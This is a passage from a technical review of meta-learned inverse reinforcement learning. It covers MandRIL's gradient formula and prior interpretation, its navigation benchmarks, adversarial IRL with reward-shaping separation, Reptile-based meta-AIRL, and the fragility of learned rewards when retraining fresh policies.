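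For states that lie along the same path, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose a route crosses ten grass cells, the driver takes it with probability ½, and one parameter sets the reward of grass. The full covariance gives that parameter a curvature of 100 × ¼ = 25, because each cell's reward affects visits to all ten. The diagonal gives 10 × ¼ = 2.5. With an inner step size of 0.02, the factor 1 − αH is 0.5 using the full covariance and 0.95 using the diagonal. A learner using the diagonal would therefore badly underestimate how strongly a step changes the reward of grass.

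The main formula also mistakenly has ∂²L_tr/∂θ² where the appendix has only the network-curvature term. Taken literally, ∂²L_tr/∂θ² is all of H, which already includes the covariance, so adding the D term would count part of the effect twice.

The error in the printed formula changes the direction of the outer step, and so the starting point that meta-training finds. It does not affect the inner step, which uses only first derivatives, or how the algorithm adapts to a new task. The experiments may not have the error at all, because software that differentiates automatically through the planning computation would include the full covariance regardless of the printed formula.

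### The starting point as a prior

MandRIL's loss does not penalise distance from the starting point, but taking only a few gradient steps keeps the adapted reward close to it. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that, when the loss is quadratic, k steps of gradient descent from θ lead to exactly the parameters that are most probable given the data and a Gaussian prior centred on θ. This is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

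The covariance of the implied prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. With one parameter and the loss ½a(φ − c)², the variance works out as

((1 − αa)^(−k) − 1) / a.

For small steps this is roughly kα. Gleave and Habryka's penalty corresponds to a variance of 1/λ, so taking more steps has much the same effect as lowering λ. MandRIL chooses the centre of the prior that gives the best rewards after adaptation, whereas Gleave and Habryka use the mean of the fitted weights.

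In the two-task example, one gradient step implies a prior variance of 0.11 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The priors share a centre, but the width of each depends on how steep that task's loss is. This is odd, because a prior should describe what is plausible before the learner knows which task it has. The interpretation also holds only for small steps. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent on task 2 overshoots the optimum and the implied variance is negative, so no Gaussian prior corresponds to that step.

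For maximum entropy IRL, the Gaussian interpretation is only approximate, even when the reward is linear, because log Z isn't quadratic. In the route example, the curvature of the loss with respect to A's reward falls from 0.22 when all rewards are zero to 0.013 when A's reward is 5. Xu and colleagues accept that the interpretation is coarse for deep networks, and that the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any posterior. They still regard the starting point and early stopping as acting like a prior.

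Even where the Bayesian interpretation is exact, the method returns a single reward with no measure of its uncertainty. Grant and colleagues propose a correction for MAML that fits a Gaussian around the adapted parameters, and Xu and colleagues suggest more fully Bayesian reward inference as future work.

### What the method costs

Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities, so MandRIL has to know the dynamics of every training environment and of the environment in which it adapts to the new task. It also needs a finite set of states, because it computes expected visitations for each one. The reward network can take camera images as input, but the underlying environment is still a small grid. In one of Xu and colleagues' test environments, the network received an 80×80 image and the grid had 400 states.

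With one inner step, each task requires one policy for the starting reward and another for the adapted reward, so a batch of 16 tasks requires solving 32 planning problems per outer step. Xu and colleagues also tried three inner steps, which raises the number to 64. Differentiating through the inner steps takes additional computation.

Adaptation is also slow when it takes more than one gradient step, because each step requires a new policy. Xu and colleagues trained with as few as one inner step but found that performance kept improving with up to 20 steps at meta-test. In their other environment they allowed up to 10. A start optimised for one step may not be the best start for 20. In Gaussian terms, 20 steps imply a prior about 20 times as wide as the one used in meta-training, if the step size is small and stays the same. The two-task example suggests that this mismatch may do little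 harm, since the total loss after 20 steps is 0.007 from the MAML start and 0.60 from the averaged one. But those steps follow the exact loss, whereas with one demonstration, extra steps also move the reward closer to fitting that demonstration alone.

In image-based navigation, MandRIL inferred better rewards from a few demonstrations than the same kind of network trained from scratch.

### Later work on the costs

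Several papers since 2024 have looked for cheaper or more general ways to compute the outer gradient. In *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) infer constraints as well as a reward, for example a limit on how much risk the expert will accept. They adapt the reward with a MAML step and pull the constraint parameters toward a learned centre with a quadratic penalty. Fitting the constraints is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact second derivatives prohibitively hard to compute. But the outer gradient never needs the whole Hessian, only its product with one vector v, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate that:

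Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + δv) − ∇L(θ − δv)) / 2δ

Here δ is a small perturbation, and in MandRIL v would be J(φ)(m(φ) − μ_test). The formula would then account for the full covariance without constructing the covariance matrix, but it would require solving two extra planning problems.

Liu and Zhu also prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where further outer steps have almost no effect. The number of outer steps needed to get within ε grows as 1/ε². A stationary point need not be the best starting point, but they note that earlier meta-IRL methods had no convergence guarantee. They also bound the error on any new task and show that it can be small if the task is close to the training tasks.

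Another paper by the same pair has a different aim, but its method also avoids the need for known dynamics and a finite state space. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward while a single demonstration is still in progress. They bring back the explicit penalty (λ/2)‖φ − θ̄‖², but they train the centre θ̄ as MAML would, by the loss on held-out demonstrations after adaptation. At the adapted parameters, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the outer gradient

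(I + H/λ)⁻¹ ∇L_test(φ),

where λ absorbs a constant that depends on the discount factor. H is now the Hessian at the end of adaptation, so the formula doesn't depend on the path that gradient descent took to get there.

The method trains its policies with soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic, two reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from sampled experience. It therefore needs no table of transition probabilities and can handle continuous states. But it still has to train a new policy for every inner step of meta-training, so it replaces repeated planning with repeated reinforcement learning.

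Sampling also makes the covariance hard to estimate again. With random transitions, the covariance term is a sum, over the states the policy visits, of the covariance due to the choice of action in each state. Estimating it would take many simulated runs from every visited state, so Liu and Zhu leave it out. For a linear reward, this removes all of H, so the outer step ignores how the adapted reward depends on the centre. For neural networks, only the network-curvature term remains. Because of this omission, their convergence bound contains a constant error that more training does not remove. The proof also applies only when the pull toward the centre is strong enough.

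Even so, the learned centre helped considerably in their experiments. They used three simulated robots that had to move at an unknown target speed, and a stock-trading simulation in which investors differed in their tolerance for risk. Each experiment had 50 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with one demonstration per test task. The table gives mean returns after the complete demonstration:

| Environment | Without the learned centre | With it | Expert |
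|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −387 | −215 | −182 |
| Walker | −892 | −655 | −634 |
| Hopper | −670 | −477 | −422 |
| Stock trading | 257 | 387 | 403 |

The learned centre closed between 78% and 92% of the gap to the expert. On HalfCheetah, the learner needed 400 of the demonstration's 1,000 steps to come close to the expert's return, compared with more than 900 without the centre. However, none of the baselines used a plain average of the training tasks as the centre, so the experiments show that a prior from related tasks helps, but not how much of the gain comes from training that prior for adaptation. The test speeds, between 1.5 and 2.0, were also well inside the training range of 0 to 3.

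Two papers from 2026 address the underlying optimisation problem in general form. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses ordinary IRL as two nested problems, where the outer one chooses the reward and the inner one finds the best policy for it. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, list meta-learning among the uses of such nested problems. When the objective includes a reward for randomness, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and they use this known form to avoid the Hessian. The number of samples their algorithm needs grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Gradient-based meta-IRL has one more level, because the starting point determines the adapted reward, which in turn determines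 the policy. MandRIL can handle the extra level because dynamic programming solves the lowest one directly, but a sampling method would have to control the errors at all three.

Researchers have also dealt with unknown dynamics by avoiding gradient steps at meta-test. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) studies very large populations of similar agents, each responding to the population's overall behaviour. It assumes no access to transition probabilities or task labels for the demonstrations, and infers a hidden task variable from a new trajectory. In July 2026, the review of few-shot IRL in *Generalize and Guide* still gave only MandRIL as an example of the gradient-based approach.

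## Tests of the learned starting point on image-based navigation

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in two simulated settings, a game-like map seen from above and a collection of furnished houses. In both, the reward network receives images, and MandRIL must infer from a few recorded paths which objects in those images matter to the expert.

### SpriteWorld

SpriteWorld is a 20×20 grid that the network receives as an 80×80 colour image. Its objects, called sprites, come from the files of the video game StarCraft. Each task uses three of 100 sprites, one as the goal and two as obstacles that carry a large penalty. The terrain is a random mix of types such as dirt, grass and water, and the expert prefers some to others, for example dirt to grass. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and has at most 15 steps.

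There are 161,700 ways to choose three sprites from 100, and each set allows three choices of goal. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 environments for meta-training and 32 for testing, so a test task almost always combines familiar sprites in a new way. On average, each sprite appeared in 30 training tasks, 10 times as the goal and 20 times as an obstacle. The learner can therefore infer little about which sprite the next expert wants from knowing which ones are on the map.

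Each test task has two layouts. The learner adapts its reward to demonstrations in the first layout. Xu and colleagues then move the same three sprites to new positions and score the reward there. The score is the expected value difference, which Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, define as the gap between two returns:

(true return of the expert's policy) − (true return of the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward)

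Both returns use the true reward, and a smaller difference is better. If the expert's policy earns 6 on average and the policy from the inferred reward earns 1, the difference is 5. Because the metric compares policies by their returns, an inferred reward that differs from the true one only by shaping can score zero. The size of the difference depends on the units of the true reward, so it can rank methods on the same tasks but has little meaning by itself.

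The rearrangement matters because a reward can fit the demonstrations while depending on the wrong features of the image. The layer sizes that Xu and colleagues list imply that the network's reward for a cell depends on a patch of the image about 30 pixels wide, or seven to eight cells. The network could therefore learn to assign high reward to the goal sprite or to a particular pattern of grass and dirt beside it. Both rewards lead the agent to the same place in the first layout, but once the sprites have moved, the second leads it to the wrong place.

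### MandRIL against the alternatives

The most direct comparison was with maximum entropy IRL from scratch, which starts from random parameters for every new task. Another baseline pre-trained a single reward network by following the average gradient over all training tasks, then fine-tuned it on the new task. Xu and colleagues also built two learners that take the demonstrations as an extra input. One receives a map of the cells the expert visited, and the other processes the visited positions in order with a recurrent network.

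Given enough demonstrations, all the methods did well in the layout used for the demonstrations. Their results differed more in the rearranged layout. MandRIL's value difference was about the same in both layouts, and with fewer than ten demonstrations it was clearly the lowest. Training from scratch was the strongest alternative and caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The two learners that took demonstrations as input did well in the first layout but badly in the rearranged one, where the recurrent learner had a value difference above 60.

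So the learned starting point saved perhaps ten to twenty demonstrations per task. That is a large saving if a person has to record each one, but the advantage disappears once demonstrations are plentiful.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with sprites that had not appeared in meta-training. MandRIL did slightly worse than with familiar sprites but still better than every alternative, including training from scratch. A network that had only memorised the 100 training sprites would not have done this well. However, the test was narrow because it used only five new sprites, which form ten sets of three, from the same game and on the same kinds of terrain.

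### Why pre-training on all the tasks hurt

Average-gradient pre-training did worse than no pre-training, even though it used the same training tasks as MandRIL. This is negative transfer, where data from other tasks makes the result worse.

The changing roles of the sprites may explain this. If a sprite is the goal in one task and an obstacle in another, a single reward function can't suit both, so training produces a compromise. Each sprite is an obstacle twice as often as it is the goal, so the average reward for reaching it is negative unless the goal is worth at least twice the obstacle penalty. The initial reward would then penalize reaching a new task's goal, and a handful of demonstrations would have to reverse that. MandRIL trains on the same conflicting tasks, but it evaluates the network only after adaptation, so a poor initial reward matters less.

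Outside SpriteWorld, ordinary pre-training has matched or beaten meta-learning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained policies on games and robot manipulation from images. Pre-training on many tasks and then fine-tuning worked as well as three meta-learning methods, or better, and took less compute. But they assume that the agent can recognise each task from a single observation, so one network can learn all the tasks without contradiction. In SpriteWorld, the same image can belong to three different tasks. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) also found that multi-task training did better than meta-learning on the same kind of data, using simulated robots and 1 to 50 demonstrations. Both papers studied policies, so neither directly contradicts the SpriteWorld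 result.

Closer evidence comes from reward inference, where Abdulhai and colleagues compared a learner pre-trained on other IRL tasks with one that had no pre-training. The learner without pre-training did as well or better in two of three domains, a fruit-picking grid and a highway driving simulator, but did poorly in the third, a roundabout. On the fruit-picking grid, the pre-trained learner had not reached the maximum reward by the end of pre-training, so pre-training may have failed to help because it left the network half-trained, rather than because the tasks conflicted. The best results in all three domains came from pre-training with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks whose rewards were known.

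### Finding and moving objects in houses

The second setting is closer to what a home robot would face. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, built it from SUNCG, a large collection of 3D models of homes. They defined 1,413 tasks across 76 house layouts and 14 objects. The agent has to either reach an object or a room (a go-to task) or move an object somewhere else (a pick-and-place task), such as a cup to the bed.

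Each house is a grid, and the agent can step forward, turn left, turn right, or interact with an object within one metre. It sees the views in all four directions. In Fu and colleagues' version, each view is a map in which every pixel already has a label such as "bed" or "cup", rather than a photograph, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from their appearance. The method still takes a lot of computation because planning needs the reward in every state. Xu and colleagues report an average of 2,257.7 images per house. Fu and colleagues found that reusing results for repeated images made the reward computation 10 to 100 times faster.

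Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training. Another 236 used new combinations of objects and locations in the training houses, and the remaining 173 took place in houses the learner had never seen. MandRIL received five demonstrations of each test task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The figures marked "about" are derived from the published results, as explained below.

| | Known houses, new combinations | New houses |
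|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place, from scratch | 42.4 | 48.1 |
| Pick-and-place, MandRIL | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Go-to, MandRIL | just over 90 | just over 90 |
| All tasks, MandRIL, as printed | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| All tasks, MandRIL, recalculated | about 71.7 | about 79.9 |

On pick-and-place tasks, MandRIL beat training from scratch by 9.9 percentage points in known houses and 8.2 in new ones, so the prior helped nearly as much in new houses. The second figure is less certain because only about 55 of the 173 tasks in new houses were pick-and-place. The lead there amounts to four or five tasks.

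The printed totals for MandRIL appear to be wrong. Each total is an average of the success rates on the two types of task, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, and every method faced the same tasks. The other methods' results imply that pick-and-place tasks made up about 49% of the tasks in known houses and about 32% in new ones. With those shares, MandRIL's totals should be about 71.7% and 79.9%. The printed totals would require shares of about 35% and 24%. They are too high by about 5.6 points in known houses and 2.7 in new ones, but the error doesn't affect the success rates for each type of task.

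Even the recalculated totals are higher in new houses, but mostly because a larger share of the tasks there are easy go-to tasks, so the rise is not good evidence of better generalisation to unfamiliar surroundings. If the new houses had the same mix as the known ones, MandRIL's total there would be about 74%. The pick-and-place tasks in the new houses also seem to have been easier, since training from scratch improved by 5.7 points, and a learner with no prior can't benefit from knowing a house. The mix is somewhat uncertain, because the success rates that Fu and colleagues printed for the same split imply a pick-and-place share in new houses anywhere from 41% to 60%, depending on the row. Comparing results by task type is therefore safer than using either set of totals.

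Fu and colleagues used these splits to test rewards inferred from a written command such as "move the cup to the bed", with no demonstration of the new task. The success rate fell from 56.7% in known houses to 32.1% in new ones on pick-and-place tasks, and from 47.8% to 39.4% on go-to tasks. MandRIL shows no such fall, but it had an easier problem. Its five demonstrations of each task show the expert moving around the new house, whereas a command only names the things that the network must find there.

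### Favourable conditions

All the demonstrations were synthetic. In the houses, Fu and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the true reward and sampled demonstrations from it. For MandRIL's meta-training in SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues used exact expert visitations computed from the true rewards, which is equivalent to having unlimited demonstrations of every training task. The results therefore show that a good prior makes a few demonstrations of a new task more useful, but not that a few demonstrations of each training task are enough to learn the prior. They also don't show how well MandRIL would learn from people, whose mistakes don't follow the maximum entropy model.

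A learner may not need to infer the rewards of the training tasks if the true ones are available. Fu and colleagues trained their network to predict the true rewards directly, which raised overall success in new houses from 36.4% to 65.7%. They treat this result as an upper bound because true rewards are not usually available in practice. But meta-training that relies on exact expert visitations also needs the true rewards, so direct prediction would have been a useful comparison for MandRIL as well.

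Xu and colleagues also had the advantage of exact planning. They computed the optimal policy for each SpriteWorld reward by dynamic programming, which finds the best path even if the reward is full of small errors. An agent that learns by trial and error may follow those errors and never reach the goal. With the language-based rewards of Fu and colleagues, success in new houses fell from 36.4% with exact planning to 8.0% when an agent had to learn its policy by deep Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Adding a shaping term based on the optimal values raised success only to 14.9%, and computing that term requires knowing the dynamics.

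MandRIL's navigation results date from 2019, and it is harder to apply to newer benchmarks. It was not among the nine baselines in the July 2026 experiments of *Generalize and Guide*. The only meta-IRL baseline was the method of Yu and colleagues, which infers a hidden task variable. It completed 15.4% of the maze tasks and averaged 11.0% over all nine tasks, compared with 81.2% for the paper's own method. *Generalize and Guide* attributes the low scores to meta-training, which used too much of a fixed training budget when the aim was to learn only one new task. MandRIL also needs many training environments, and it requires known dynamics and a finite set of states, which the robot tasks lack.

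## Adversarial reward learning and its first meta-learned version

A walking robot has no finite list of states for MandRIL to plan over, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Dividing each quantity into intervals quickly produces too many states. If 20 numbers describe the robot and each has ten intervals, there are 10²⁰ states. The transition probabilities are usually unknown too, even when researchers can run a simulator as often as they like.

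Simulating the optimal policy for the current reward gives an estimate of the expected visitations, which can replace the exact computation. But training a new policy by trial and error after every change to the reward can take millions of steps. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) instead keeps a single policy and improves it a little after each change to the reward.

### A classifier that contains the reward

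Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built AIRL around a classifier, usually called the discriminator. It estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner's current policy π:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here f is a function to be learned, and π is the learner's own policy, so the learner knows it. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability exp(f(s, a)), the formula is Bayes' rule for equal numbers of expert and learner examples. The classifier therefore improves as exp(f) gets closer to the expert's action probabilities.

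Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust f so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D turns the policy's reward into f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term rewards actions that resemble the expert's. The second, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the policy's entropy, so the third step trains the policy on the usual maximum entropy objective. The second step raises f on expert pairs in proportion to 1 − D and lowers it on learner pairs in proportion to D. When exp(f) equals the policy's action probabilities, D is ½ everywhere, and this update is half the maximum entropy gradient, except that it uses sampled visits instead of computed ones.

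Suppose the driver takes routes A, B and C on 90%, 7% and 3% of trips, and the learner starts by choosing at random. A fully trained classifier then gives these values:

| Route | Expert | Learner | D | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 33.3% | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| B | 7% | 33.3% | 0.17 | −1.56 |
| C | 3% | 33.3% | 0.08 | −2.41 |

The learner shifts towards A until its route choices match the driver's. Then D is ½ and the learner's reward is zero on every route. The function f still ranks the routes, with A above B by log(90/7), as in the maximum likelihood fit. But if the only demonstration is one trip along A, the ideal classifier sends f for B and C to minus infinity. AIRL makes IRL possible in larger environments, but it needs a prior as much as maximum likelihood IRL does.

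An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates in the same way but uses an unrestricted classifier. Once the learner matches the expert, that classifier outputs ½ everywhere, so no reward can be recovered from it. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL imitates about as well as GAIL. With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839 and GAIL scored 1,643, compared with 1,811 for the expert. A version of AIRL that classified whole trajectories instead of single steps scored −671 because it overfitted and gave the policy a poor signal.

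### Separating the reward from its shaping

In a task with several steps, f at the optimum equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the maximum entropy model, this is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's overall prospects in that state. The advantage is a shaped reward that depends on where each action leads in the training environment, so f is not yet the reward the researcher wants.

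Fu and colleagues show the danger with a three-state example. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. Shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, so that the agent earns +1 for taking a and −1 for taking b. Action a is the better choice under both rewards. If the two actions then swap destinations, b becomes the better choice under the true reward, but an agent that maximises the shaped reward still takes a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

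AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in the reward r. Since r depends only on the state, it cannot score actions directly. After training, the researcher keeps r and discards h.

The learned reward r equals the true reward r\* up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, training reaches the optimal f, and chains of direct links connect every pair of states. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

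The proof is short. Let V(s) be the best expected return from s, including the bonus for entropy. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is r\*(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

r(s) − h(s) − r\*(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same in every state that can follow s. The links extend this to all states, so h = V + c for some constant c, and r = r\* + (1 − γ)c.

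Without the links, the reward can be ambiguous. For example, if an agent in a corridor must step left or right each time, it always moves between even- and odd-numbered cells, and no chain connects the two kinds. A reward that adds one amount on even cells and another on odd cells can then fit equally well. Letting the agent stand still removes the ambiguity.

The leftover constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but not when the agent can end an episode early. As *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) points out, a mostly negative learned reward encourages the agent to end the episode as soon as possible, whether or not it has done the task.

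According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the split is only approximate when transitions are random or the reward may depend on actions. Even so, in a 16-state test with randomly drawn transition matrices, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward with the state-only version, while a version that also used actions learned a shaped reward. They then changed two continuous environments. When they moved the wall in a maze, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently led a new policy to the goal. When they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, the reward from state-only AIRL produced a return of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing a GAIL policy.

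The state-only restriction hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions, as in HalfCheetah, where the restricted version scored 892, less than half the score of the unrestricted one. For rewards without this restriction, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which one expert is enough for the reward to transfer under small changes in dynamics. Its guarantee for arbitrary changes requires at least two experts acting under sufficiently different dynamics.

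### Reptile's update

MAML differentiates through every inner step, and in AIRL those steps include rounds of policy training. To save computation, Gleave and Habryka chose a simpler meta-learning algorithm called Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Reptile picks a task, takes k ordinary gradient steps from the shared start θ to reach adapted parameters φ, and moves the start part of the way there:

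θ ← θ + ε(φ − θ)

The number ε sets how far it moves. Reptile needs no second derivatives and no held-out demonstrations.

With k = 1, Reptile is the same as averaged training, so it settles at 9 in the earlier two-task example, where the optima were 0 and 10. With five inner steps it settles at about 7.1, and with very many steps it approaches 5, halfway between the optima. After five steps of adaptation, the total loss is 8.8 when starting from 7.1, compared with 14.1 when starting from 9. Full MAML trained for five steps would start almost exactly at 0 and finish with almost no loss, so Reptile gains only part of the available benefit in this example.

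Nichol and colleagues explain the benefit by expanding the update for small step sizes. The expanded update contains the average gradient and a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task more alike, so that a step fitted to one batch also helps on the others. Relative to the average gradient, this term has weight (k − 1)α/2 in Reptile, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and 2(k − 1)α in full MAML, where α is the inner step size. If the batches contain different demonstrations, the term encourages the generalization across demonstrations that inferring a reward from only a few requires.

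### Meta-AIRL

The 2018 paper by Gleave and Habryka that introduced the shared-average penalty also contains the first meta-learned version of AIRL. Meta-training samples a task, starts AIRL from the shared reward network, runs several steps on the task's demonstrations, and then applies the Reptile update to the shared network. At meta-test, AIRL starts from the learned network and trains on the new task's demonstrations.

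AIRL also needs a policy, and Reptile's shared start covers only the reward. Gleave and Habryka tried two solutions:

- **Random policy.** Each time meta-training samples a task, the policy starts again from random parameters. They expected this to work only where a random agent can reach most of the state space, because the classifier learns nothing about states that neither the expert nor the learner visits.
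- **One policy per task.** Each training task keeps its own policy between visits. The reward network then has to adapt to policies at various stages of training. But a stored policy improves only when its task comes up, so with many tasks it can fall far behind the current reward. They suggest training on small batches of tasks to limit this.

### The symmetric mountain car

The test used a car in a valley between two mountains, each with a flag on top. The reward is 100 for touching the goal flag and −100 for touching the decoy, and touching either ends the episode. There is also a penalty that grows with the square of the force the car applies.

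In the fixed version, the goal is always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. In the variable version, the goal is the red flag in one task and the blue flag in the other, and the flags switch sides at random between episodes. Gleave and Habryka meta-trained on both tasks in each version and then fine-tuned on one of them, so the fine-tuning task had already appeared in meta-training.

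When the goal side was fixed, single-task AIRL and meta-AIRL both found near-optimal policies from a single trajectory, so meta-learning had little to improve. When the side varied, single-task AIRL could not reliably find a good policy even after 100 trajectories, and meta-AIRL also failed. Reptile moves the initial parameters towards whatever parameters AIRL reaches, so it learns nothing useful if AIRL makes no consistent progress.

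Each plotted score is the best of five seeds. This makes the failures more convincing, but some seeds may have failed in the fixed version despite its near-optimal scores.

A learned prior should have helped in the variable version. One trip to a blue flag on the left fits both "go left" and "go to the blue flag", but the goal in both training tasks is a colour, which favours the second reading. More demonstrations resolve the ambiguity without a prior, since five would all show the same side only about 6% of the time. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain why AIRL failed with 100 demonstrations.

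### Do two modes explain the failure?

Gleave and Habryka attribute the failure to the expert's behaviour having two modes: it goes left in some episodes and right in others. They suspect something like mode collapse, a common fault in adversarial training. In mode collapse, the learner produces only some of the behaviours it should. They conclude that AIRL performs well only when the optimal policy has a single mode.

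A poorly fitted reward could cause the same failure in this experiment as a collapsed policy. The state includes the positions of both flags, so the expert has two modes only across episodes. Given those positions, one direction is correct, and a policy that outputs a single preferred action could represent that. The variable version also needs a more complicated reward. If the goal is always on the left, a reward that increases to the left is enough, but if the sides change, the effect of the car's position has to reverse with them.

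Later work confirms that mode collapse affects related methods. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that GAIL assumes a single mode of behaviour and blends different strategies into one that no expert would use. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) describes policies in robot experiments that copy only the part of a motion that earns a high reward. It reduces the problem by changing the classifier's loss and giving the classifier several consecutive states. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) replaces the single-mode policy with a mixture, and reports that no other method it tested consistently captured all the modes while recovering a detailed reward.

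However, AIRL can succeed even when the goal changes between episodes. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave AIRL 100 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for a point that changed every episode, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Those points all lay within a 20-centimetre cube, so neighbouring goals called for similar movements, unlike two flags on opposite mountains. The claim about single-mode policies should therefore be limited to tasks that require very different behaviours, where AIRL may still struggle.

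### Rewards that cannot train a fresh policy

Gleave and Habryka's second finding is more damaging for meta-IRL, because reward adaptation depends on training a new policy on the finished reward. This training failed from most random starting points, even when the policy trained alongside the reward performed well.

Fu and colleagues had already described the cause in an appendix. The classifier learns to separate the expert from the current policy, which late in training behaves much like the expert. The reward can then lose the signal it gave to earlier, less skilled policies, which a new policy needs when it starts training. As a partial remedy, they also trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

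*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest later support. Across a set of continuous control tasks, it found that rewards from conventional deep IRL consistently failed to produce optimal agents when training restarted from scratch, even in the original environment. Classical IRL solves for a new policy after every reward update, so its final reward is already known to work when training starts from scratch. AIRL saves computation by improving the old policy only slightly after each update, but this doesn't ensure that its final reward can train a new policy. *EvIL* improved retraining by averaging several reward networks, resetting the policy at random during training, and using a more stable loss.

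McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same failure in rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. On HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer improved it but made fresh policies worse. They suspect that the data came to consist mostly of good behaviour and so gave too little guidance to an untrained policy. This evidence is indirect, since comparisons differ from demonstrations.

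The failure is not universal. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) trained new policies to expert level on its own rewards in every original environment except Hopper. In the arm-reaching task, new policies trained on AIRL's reward also succeeded 96% of the time when the goals came from the same region as before. When Szot and colleagues greatly enlarged the region, success fell to 34%. Their own method, which adjusts the reward according to how well the resulting policy matches the expert, succeeded 76% of the time there.

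Some apparent failures may only be slow learning. In a simple navigation test with new starting positions, an agent trained on AIRL's reward was still far from the goal on average after 5 million steps, but close to it after 15 million. The reward peaked in nearly the right place but gave little guidance elsewhere.

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from Arctic voyages by 202 vessels, then froze the rewards and trained new policies on them. With a form of AIRL that omits the split between reward and shaping, the new policies reached 59% of held-out goals. The same reward predicted the next move much better than a linear one, but the complete routes derived from it were 12 to 14 times too long. A reward can therefore be unsafe to optimise even if it predicts moves well or the policy trained jointly with it performs well.

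### Adapting the reward and the policy together

Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy along with the reward, though they thought this would first require much better meta-reinforcement learning. In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, Wang, Li and Chan (2021) tried this on simulated lane changes. At each moment, the vehicle chooses which gap between cars to aim for and whether to move over now, based on 44 numbers describing its own motion and the surrounding traffic.

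They applied Reptile to both the classifier and the policy. Within each task, the classifier took 50 updates for every policy update, so that it would give useful rewards early. In the outer step, the classifier's initial parameters moved halfway towards their adapted values, and the policy's moved a quarter of the way.

The training tasks were two driving styles, conservative and neutral, with 3,000 demonstrations each. The test task was aggressive driving, with between 5 and 50 demonstrations and ten rounds of adaptation. Wang and colleagues compared the method with AIRL from scratch and with a model that they pre-trained on both styles and then fine-tuned. With about ten demonstrations, meta-AIRL changed lanes successfully in nearly all of its 300 test episodes, and its success rate rose faster than that of either baseline. The table compares the distribution of each driving measure with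 the expert's, where a smaller difference is better:

| Measure | Meta-AIRL | Pre-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Pre-training also helped on every measure, unlike in SpriteWorld, where the training tasks conflicted. The driving styles have a common goal, a safe lane change.

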